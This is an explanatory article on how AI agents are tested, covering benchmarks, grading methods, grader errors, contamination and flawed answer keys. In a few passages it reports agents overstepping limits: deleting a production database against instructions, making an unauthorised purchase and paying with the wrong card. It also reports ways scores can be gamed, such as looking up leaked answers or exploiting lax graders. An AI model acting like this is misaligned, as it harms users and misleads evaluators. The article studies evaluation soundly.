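# Evaluating AI agents across many tasks

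## How does testing an agent differ from testing a model on a prompt?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or messaging a customer, sees the result, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of budget. Companies use agents to repair software, answer support requests and gather information. Researchers, developers and buyers test how often agents do such work correctly by giving them many tasks, letting them act, and judging the results. This practice, called agent evaluation, grew out of testing language models on single questions, and it still uses a fixed set of problems and a percentage score.

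In a single-question test, a tester might ask a model when the Suez Canal opened, and a program checks whether the reply contains "1869". The test changes nothing outside this exchange. The tester can ask a thousand such questions in a few minutes, and the score is the share of correct answers.

### A refund request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. It includes a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The task below combines a reservation and a set of rules from the paper with a conversation invented for illustration. Chen Jackson has a business-class round trip from Dallas to Los Angeles, bought with a gift card for 4,986 dollars. The date in the simulation is 15 May 2024. Jackson booked the trip on 2 May, and the first flight leaves on 22 May. Jackson wants to cancel and get the money back.

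Jackson is a second language model. It improvises its wording from a short instruction that specifies who the customer is and what they want. The agent cannot see this instruction. It has a policy document and thirteen tools, which are its only access to the database. Six of the tools can change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a trip. The customer and database together form the *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on. The *scaffold* is the software that connects the model to the environment. It gives the model the policy and tool descriptions, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. In this test, the loop ends after at most 30 actions.

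Jackson asks for a refund. The policy requires a user ID, a reservation ID and a reason before any cancellation, so the agent asks for them. It then calls a tool to look up the reservation and finds a business class ticket, booked on 2 May without insurance. Under the rules, anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but that window closed almost two weeks ago. After that, economy passengers need travel insurance and a reason it covers, unless the airline cancelled the flight. Business passengers may always cancel if they have not yet flown any part of the trip, so the request is allowed. The agent describes the cancellation, gets Jackson's explicit approval and calls the cancellation tool. It tells Jackson that 4,986 dollars will go back to the gift card in five to seven business days. Jackson then sends a stop signal, which ends the *run*, one attempt by an agent at one task. The full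 record of messages, actions and results is the *transcript*.

What remains is the *grader*, the procedure that decides whether the run succeeded. Here it is a short program. The people who wrote the task worked out beforehand what the database should look like at the end, and they worded the customer's instruction so that only one end state is correct. The program compares the actual database with that end state, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the amount. Yao and colleagues write the result as a product,

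$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

in which each factor is 0 or 1. A run passes only if the database is exactly right and the agent gave the required information.

If the agent had sent Jackson a polite message about the refund but never called the tool, the database would still show the trip and the run would score 0. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, similarly distinguishes between a booking agent saying it has booked a flight and the reservation existing in the database. If Jackson had an economy ticket and no insurance, and wanted to cancel because of a change of plans, the agent should leave the database unchanged. The cancellation tool does not check the rules, so an agent that gave in to a pleading customer could cancel the trip, and it would fail the test. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check has gaps. An agent that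 makes an allowed cancellation without waiting for the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes.

The vocabulary varies between authors. Many write *trial* or *rollout* for a run, *trajectory* or *trace* for a transcript, and *harness* for a scaffold.

### What changes once a model can act

In a question test, every model gets the same input, whereas in an agent test most of the input depends on what the agent has already done. In τ-bench, the same action on the same database state always gives the same new state and the same reply. But the customer is played by a language model, which may word its answer differently each time. Two runs of the refund task can therefore diverge at the second message, leaving the agent with a different conversation in each run.

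An agent's early mistakes can affect its later steps. In one of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer wanted to exchange both a keyboard and a thermostat from one order, but the shop's policy allowed only one exchange per order. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o exchanged one item and then could not exchange the other. Agents can recover from some errors, though. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and examined transcripts from several of the benchmarks. Runs in which the agent repaired a failed tool call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and errors may be easier to repair on easier tasks.

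A task also usually has more than one correct sequence of steps. The refund agent may ask for the two IDs together or one after the other, and may look up the customer's profile or skip it, and the database ends up the same. This is the main reason to grade the end state rather than the steps. But a grader that accepts only one end state can still reject a good solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. This gave the customer a better result than the task's writers had in mind, but the grader marked it as a failure.

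Cost is another difference. In 2024 Yao and colleagues paid 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer on each retail run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about 40,000 dollars on their runs, an average of a little under two dollars each, but the cost per run varied widely. They left out one pairing, Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-navigation test called Online Mind2Web, because they expected it to cost about 20,000 dollars on its own. Cost is one likely reason benchmarks typically report one number from a single run of each task, a habit that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

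An agent can also do damage when it fails, whereas a model that gives the wrong date for the Suez Canal harms nobody during the test. Rabanser and colleagues note that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without its user's authorisation. Simulated airlines and copies of websites let testers observe such behaviour without harming anyone, but the score may not reflect it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details online. In their flight-booking runs, they found agents paying with the wrong card.

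### What the score estimates

A tester who reports that an agent passed 55% of a task suite usually wants to say something about tasks outside the suite and runs that never took place. The quantity of interest is an expected success rate. Let $p_t(m,s,b)$ be the probability that a run at task $t$ succeeds, given a model $m$, a scaffold $s$ and a budget $b$ (a cap on actions, text or money). Let $D$ be the population of tasks that the tester cares about. Then the target is

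$$S(m,s,b) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\,[\,p_t(m,s,b)\,],$$

the average of those probabilities over the population. Nobody can observe it directly. A tester draws $T$ tasks, runs each of them $K$ times, records $y_{t,k} = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, and computes

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{t,k}.$$

A small invented example has four airline tasks and five runs at each.

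| Task | Successes in 5 runs | Success rate | Share of suite | Share of real calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a business trip | 5 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% |
| Book a flight with one stop | 4 | 0.8 | 25% | 10% |
| Refuse a forbidden cancellation | 2 | 0.4 | 25% | 10% |
| Change several bookings at once | 0 | 0.0 | 25% | 10% |

The suite gives every task equal weight, so the estimate is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.0) / 4 = 0.55. At an airline where seven callers in ten want a plain cancellation and one in ten wants each of the other three tasks, the expected success rate is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.0) = 0.82. Both calculations use the same agent and the same runs, and differ only in the chosen population of tasks.

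Real suites show the same dependence. With the same method, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of the retail runs in τ-bench and 35.2% of the airline runs. Neither figure is GPT-4o's success rate at customer service in general, because measuring that would require a defined population of customer-service requests, and no one has written one down. The score also depends on how runs are counted. If an agent must pass a retail task in all of eight runs to get credit for it, GPT-4o's retail score falls from 61.2% to less than 25%.

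Even the model can vary under a single name. Developers offer the same model with different amounts of reasoning before each reply, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without notice while keeping its address the same.

The scaffold can matter more than the choice between two good models. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from GPT-4o's instructions in the airline tasks, its success rate dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%. A larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without stated rules or goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold. A scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, raised the score to 99.9%. The developer Simon Willison noted that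 the higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. Other scaffolds barely differ in accuracy. On the assistant benchmark GAIA, an earlier edition of the leaderboard, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), lists GPT-4.1 at 50.3% with one scaffold and 49.7% with another, although the first cost about 50% more.

Which of two agents looks better can depend on the budget. In the same edition, Claude Opus 4 with high reasoning effort scored 64.8% on GAIA for $666, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini with low effort scored 58.2% for $73. Opus 4 is the better choice for a buyer who will pay anything for accuracy, but a buyer with $100 to spend on the 165 questions could not have finished the test with it. A limit on steps has a similar effect. τ-bench allows 30 actions per task, so an agent that needs 31 fails even if its plan is sound.

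### From question answering to agents

Developers tested earlier language models mainly with one prompt and one response. Between July 2023 and June 2024, four research groups published benchmarks in which the model had to take actions.

*WebArena* (2023) consists of 812 tasks on working websites that the researchers host. The agent receives a request in everyday language and has to carry it out in the browser. A program then checks the outcome. For a purchase, it confirms that the order exists, not merely that a confirmation page appeared. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%.

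*SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, tests agents on everyday programming work, using 2,294 issues reported on the code-hosting site GitHub for 12 Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and the text of an issue, and must change the code to fix the problem. The grader then runs the project's tests. Those that failed because of the problem must now pass, and the change must not break the others. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to more than 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a later selection of the tasks.

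*GAIA* (2023), by Mialon and colleagues, looks most like an older question test, since each item has one short answer that a program can match exactly. The difficulty is in the steps needed to reach that answer. One of the easier questions, reprinted in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need, at his record pace, to cover the distance to the Moon at its closest. The agent must find his record, find the distance on the Wikipedia page named in the question, convert the units and round. Harder items involve files, several tools and long plans. In the scores that *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) collected, people reached 91% and GPT-4 with plugins reached 14.6%, even with the help of a person who picked the plugins for each question. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, which covers the 165 public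 questions, the most accurate of fifteen agents had a score of 79.2% in 2026.

τ-bench followed in June 2024 with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Its additions were a customer who talks back and reveals things only when asked, and a rulebook that sometimes obliges the agent to refuse. Sierra, the company where its authors worked, has since extended it. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* corrects many of the original tasks and adds a bank whose rules lie scattered over 698 documents.

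New benchmarks now stay hard for only months. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and that summer ARC Prize (2026) still described the benchmark's puzzles as easy for people but "hard for today's AI". GPT-6 Astra's scores followed in September. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by early December, again with the adapted scaffold.

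## Which tasks should a test include?

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, but it fully completed only 42.6% of the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. These averages differ so much partly because they describe different populations of tasks. In the airline example, new weights changed one agent's score, but they can also change which of two agents scores higher.

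If task $t$ has weight $w_t$, and a run at it succeeds with probability $p_t$, the weighted score is

$$S_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,p_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Suppose an accounting firm tries two agents on 100 tasks and values each task at what the firm would pay a person to do it. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Number of tasks | Value of each | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
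| Answer a client's letter | 50 | $50 | 90% | 70% |
| Reconcile a month's accounts | 30 | $200 | 60% | 60% |
| Value a company | 20 | $2,000 | 20% | 50% |

If every task counts equally, agent A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 67% and agent B scores 63%. The letters are worth $2,500 in total, the accounts $6,000 and the valuations $40,000. If tasks are weighted by value, agent A completes $13,850 of the $48,500, or 29%, and agent B completes $25,350, or 52%. Agent A is 20 points better at letters and 30 points worse at valuations, so it leads only if letters have more than 1.5 times the weight of valuations. They have 2.5 times the weight when every task counts equally, but only one sixteenth when tasks are weighted by value. If agent A were better at all three kinds of task, it would lead under any weighting.

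Real tasks vary in value at least as much. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from office work. It estimates each task's value by multiplying the hours an expert needs by the median wage in that occupation. The median task is worth $147 and the most valuable one $32,029, which is about 6% of the total value of all 1,320 tasks.

Wages are a rough way to weight tasks, though, because they don't reflect how often a task comes up, and an agent's worst mistakes may cost far more than the work was worth. OpenAI says another of its tests, SWE-Lancer, uses what clients paid for freelance software projects.

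### Every environment a computer can simulate

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits about one millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The weights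 also keep the sum over infinitely many environments finite.

The definition is attractive because nobody has to pick the tasks. It applies to any agent, human or artificial, and doesn't depend on what people find difficult or useful.

But nobody can compute the measure exactly, because finding $K(\mu)$ requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run for a very long time before they produce anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only asymptotically, meaning that approximations can approach the true value but never reach it with certainty. Their practical version draws random programs, uses them as environments and averages the rewards an agent earns.

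The weights are also a problem for anyone who wants to know whether an agent can do a job. If the shortest program for τ-bench's simulated airline had 10,000 bits, its weight would be $2^{-10000}$, so an agent could fail every airline task without any visible effect on its score. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of a shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but shortening it by even 100 bits multiplies its weight by $2^{100}$. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

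### How quickly an agent learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks measuring skill is a mistake. A developer can produce high skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training. Suppose two agents play a new game equally well, one after 20 rounds of practice and the other after 20 million. They get the same score, although the first learned far more from each round.

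In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the measure is an average over the tasks $T$ in some chosen scope:

$$I \approx \operatorname*{average}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T}\,\right].$$

$G_T$ is the generalization difficulty, or how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E_T$ is the experience it gained while learning. The full formula also averages over possible courses of training. Chollet defines these quantities through the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute this measure exactly either. It still needs a scope of tasks and a weight $\omega_T$ for each. Chollet addresses this by comparing machines with people on tasks that require only the basic knowledge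 people share.

The ARC benchmarks are a practical substitute. Their puzzles are meant to be new to whoever attempts them, and ARC-AGI-3 scoring considers how many actions an agent needs. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, reports in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Astra's much lower pass rate on professional tasks fits that objection, but those tasks also take longer and require specialist software and knowledge.

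### Sampling from paid work

A third approach is to start from the work people are paid to do. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues selected nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

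Professionals with an average of 14 years in the job wrote the tasks from their own work. The agent gets a request, often with files, and has to hand in a finished product. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. Tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

An expert from the same occupation sees the request and ranks two or more deliverables without being told who made them. The headline number is the share of comparisons in which the agent's work beats or ties with the human expert's. It is not a success rate, because work that loses can still be acceptable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and they called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic.

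In the original *GDPval* study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% wins or ties. A later conference poster reported about 74% for the top model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More recent results come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with one another. It reports Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The uncertainty is about 26 points either way, so this is effectively a tie. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 should win a comparison with it with probability

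$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1866-1600)/400}} \approx 0.82.$$

These ratings don't show how often the models would beat a human expert.

GDPval uses pay to choose occupations but not to weight them. The 220 tasks OpenAI has made public include five from each occupation, so concierges count as much as software developers.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, aimed for more breadth. The team went through 1,016 entries in a US government database of occupations and ended up with 117 occupations whose work suits a computer-based test. They grouped these into 51 subdomains, from manufacturing to law, and added four newer fields. By their classification, GDPval covers 16 of the 55 subdomains, SWE-bench covers five, and 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13.

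Experts contributed completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. Engineers then turned each project into a task on a virtual machine, with the necessary files and software and a hidden reference solution. In one task, the agent has to simulate how molten plastic fills a mould and report the pressures, times and weights. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 navigated the software but estimated some of the values instead of reading them from a finished simulation, and scored 0.476 out of 1.

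Agents' Last Exam reports both a pass rate, which is the share of tasks with full credit, and a score, which is the average including partial credit. In the paper, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the tasks. On the hardest 38 tasks, the average pass rate across agents was below 1%. By late November 2026, Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%. The two measures are easy to confuse. OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which was its score, while its pass rate on the same tasks was 34.2%.

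Some of the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% may come from a change of tasks. The archived first version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard used 147 public tasks, and the revised version used 122. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the old set and 43.4% of the new one. Its score, which is a separate measure from its pass rate, was higher than GPT-6 Astra's on the old set (63.2% to 59.3%) but lower on the new one (71.6% to 73.1%). The gap on the new set is small enough that it could also come from chance differences between runs.

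The fields also have very unequal weight. The revised set has 19 tasks each from business, computing and health, but two from law and one from the social sciences. This mix affects the overall score because agents do much better in some fields than in others. Sun and colleagues found mean scores of roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, and below 25% in education. The same agents would score lower on a set with more education tasks. The choice of tasks affects scores even more in small suites. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), for example, spreads 46 tasks over 21 categories, and its largest groups include interactive games.

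Two tests of professional work can rank a new model and an older one in opposite orders. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, up from 53.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On an earlier version of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points below Sol, which corresponds to winning about 44% of direct comparisons. The difference in tasks may not be the only reason, because the two tests also grade differently, and Astra took 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA while Sol took 45.

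A buyer with one kind of work in mind may be better off with a test of that field alone. The law software company Harvey has a set of 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A law firm would learn more from those than from an average score across 122 tasks, two of which are legal.

### Work that seldom gets into a test

Testers can only include tasks that they can set up and grade, however carefully they sample occupations. Agents' Last Exam, by Sun and colleagues, rejects the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no objective standard separates a good result from a bad one. It accepts a task to rebuild an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original. Much of a game designer's work is closer to the rejected task.

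Human graders can judge more kinds of work, but they are expensive. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), Agents' Last Exam uses rule-based grading, while another professional test, APEX-Agents, uses a language model and GDPval uses experts. For each model, the GDPval team collected nine comparisons per task, nearly 2,000 in total, and each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average.

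Testers also prefer tasks that a newcomer could start on at once. GDPval leaves out work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or talking to other people. Its requests also explain the task in full, while in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what is wanted. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find certain data or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tries to correct another part of this bias by linking professional assignments, so that an agent can use what it learned in earlier ones.

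The sandbox also limits which tasks a test can include. It is a closed environment that keeps an agent from doing damage and gives every run the same start. Live websites don't fit, because they change between runs. For the desktop test OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's result on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. This makes runs easier to repeat but leaves out tasks that need the live web.

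These filters probably make agents score higher than they would on work in general. Developers can most easily train a model by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the result, and those tasks are also the easiest to put in a test. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents do better in fields close to programming partly because the agents' training covers those fields far more.

The size of the error is hard to know because nobody has results for the missing work. Suppose 30% of a company's computer work could pass a test's admission rules, and an agent succeeds at 80% of that. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 24% (0.3 × 0.8), if it fails at everything else, to 94% (0.24 + 0.7), if it succeeds at everything else. Running more tasks that pass the rules can't narrow this range.

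Some authors also select tasks because current models fail at them, which lowers scores. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a training set of office tasks whose creators looked for work that strong models couldn't reliably complete. Selecting test tasks this way can distort comparisons between models. For example, two models might each solve half of all candidate tasks, independently of each other. If the test includes only the tasks that the first model failed, that model starts at 0%, while the second still scores about 50%.

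### Leaked tasks and their replacements

Public tasks become less useful as they spread. Developers train models on large amounts of web text, which may contain test tasks, solutions and discussions of both, a problem called contamination. For example, SWE-bench uses issues from public projects that programmers have already fixed. A model trained on the fix for an issue may be able to reproduce it without working out the problem. Developers may also train on tasks that closely resemble those in a popular test.

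A modest leak can raise a score a lot. If an agent would pass 40% of unseen tasks, but a quarter of the suite has leaked and it passes all of those, it scores 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 55%.

Agents that can search the web can also cheat, on purpose or not, by finding the answers during the test. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam's 2,500 expert-level questions, so agents that search without a filter may have inflated scores.

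One check is to write new tasks after a model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new tasks. OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench, in which agents turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. Memory of older vulnerabilities could explain part of the drop, but the new set may also be harder. If an older model, trained before either set existed, did equally well on both, difficulty would be a less likely explanation.

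Keeping tasks private avoids much of the problem. Sun and colleagues released only 150 of their 1,490 tasks, some of which still awaited a final check. About every six months, they plan to move some private tasks into the public set and retire old ones. This approach has considerable drawbacks. Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes and have to trust whoever holds them. Experts must keep writing new tasks, and each change to the set makes scores harder to compare over time. The tasks also aren't completely private, because a tester who uses a model over the internet sends them to the company that runs it.

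Tests can also draw on a steady supply of new material. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects new problems from programming competitions. But few other kinds of work regularly produce new tasks with reliable answers.

A program can also generate tasks. For the refund request in τ-bench, it could vary the customer, the dates, the ticket class and the insurance, and work out the correct end state from the airline's rules. It can produce thousands of new cases this way with almost no extra work per case, and a memorised answer is of little use. But someone has to write the generator, and a mistake in its rules would make many of the answers wrong. If the generator is public, developers can train on as many of its cases as they like.

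The cases also resemble one another more than separate projects do. Agents' Last Exam has a machining task with 18 workpieces, all graded by the same program. Such cases are useful for checking whether an agent can repeat a procedure on new inputs. In a plain average, though, 18 versions of one machining job would count as much as 18 projects from different fields.

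## How can a test tell whether the agent did the task?

A bug in the program that grades the 18 machining jobs in Agents' Last Exam may make all 18 grades wrong. A grader can accept a run in which the agent didn't do the task, or reject one in which it did. How often each error happens depends largely on what the grader checks.

### Four kinds of automatic grader

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If it requires an exact match, it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "November 1869" where the stored answer is "1869". Graders can also be too strict about numbers. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, accepted too narrow a range of values. This understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues,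 2026). A more lenient grader only checks that the reply contains the stored answer, so it also accepts "not 1869" or a list of every year of the century. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent could pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks by printing the whole database.

For code, the grader usually runs software tests, which accept faulty code if they never trigger the fault. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and the grader compares each program's output with a reference program's on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the test overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because the inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout.

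Tests reject working code if they require details that the task never mentioned. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, because the programmer who fixed the original issue happened to write one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that a correct fix fails if it has no function with that name.

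A state check, like the one in τ-bench, inspects the environment after the agent stops. It can't distinguish an agent that correctly refused a request from one that did nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database alone. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty replies therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o.

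State checks can reject good end states that nobody foresaw, as with Claude Opus 4.5's loophole in τ²-bench. They can also break when the environment changes. In the part of the desktop test OSWorld that uses the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 points. Sometimes the environment is faulty from the start. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in MedAgentBench, a test with simulated medical records, that reports a successful change but writes nothing, so a state check would find no change however well the agent did.

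The fourth kind of grader is another language model, which reads the agent's answer or transcript and grades it against written criteria. It can recognise a correct answer in almost any wording, but it may also accept an agent's report of work that the agent never did. In WebArena, the model grader accepted an empty reply to questions whose correct answer was "N/A".

Judges can also be inconsistent. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a tool-use test graded by a language model, 23 times with the same agent and settings, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. They attribute the spread to the grading, though some of it may come from the agent.

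*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compared a judge with a state check on 99 transcripts of shop tasks in τ²-bench. The two agreed on 74% of them. That sounds decent, but two graders that each pass most runs will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.09, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. The number doesn't tell us which grader was wrong, and the two may have looked at different parts of the task.

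### What these errors do to a score

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of failures that the grader accepts, and $r$ the share of successes that it rejects. The measured rate is

$$m = p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,a.$$

If an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs, and the grader accepts 5% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, the measured success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%. Seven of every 100 grades are wrong, but four are rejected successes and three are accepted failures, so they mostly cancel out. When the true success rate is near 0% or 100%, almost all the errors are of one kind, so few of them cancel out.

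| True success rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 40% | 39.0% |
| 98% | 88.3% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed runs and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones. An agent that succeeds in 2% of its runs would then have a measured success rate more than three times its true rate, and almost three quarters of the runs it passed would be failures. A perfect agent would appear to fail one run in ten. It would also be hard to tell from an agent that fails one run in fifty, because their measured rates would be less than two points apart. This problem grows as agents improve, since a grader that was good enough for agents scoring 40% may be useless for comparing agents that almost always succeed.

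A tester who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

$$p = \frac{m-a}{1-a-r} = \frac{0.39-0.05}{0.85} = 0.40.$$

To estimate how often a test wrongly passes or rejects a run, people have to check a sample of passed runs and a sample of failed ones. A score correction based on one agent's error rates may not work for another agent. For example, a test will probably reject more correct solutions from an agent that finds unusual ones than from an agent that works the way the test's writers expected. Repeating the runs doesn't help if the errors come from particular tasks, because a wrong answer key rejects the same correct solution every time.

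### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks by hand. In one airline task, the stored solution gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the reservation, which this customer doesn't want to do. An agent that follows the policy therefore fails. In a retail task, the stored solution exchanges an item for the identical item, which the shop forbids.

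The team also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. For example, a simulated customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the grader accepts only one of them. The team estimated the highest achievable score at roughly 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail tasks.

Princeton lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as flawed, citing this audit. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks independently and found 25 flawed: nine have answers that conflict with the policy, eight have ambiguous instructions, and eight have database or grading errors. The two lists share 20 tasks and differ on nine, so some of these judgments are debatable, but both teams found about half of the airline tasks flawed.

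Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version and ran three models on both.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the corrected tasks. The three original scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen on the corrected tasks is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the improvement may come from the clearer instructions rather than the corrected answers, since the new version changed both.

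Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all five runs. Averaged over 13 agents, it was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without flaws, so the average on the 25 flawed tasks was only (50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%) / 25 = 1.6%. It was this low partly because they began their search for flaws with tasks that agents almost never passed. That is a sensible way to find tests that reject good work, but it's likely to miss tests that accept bad work.

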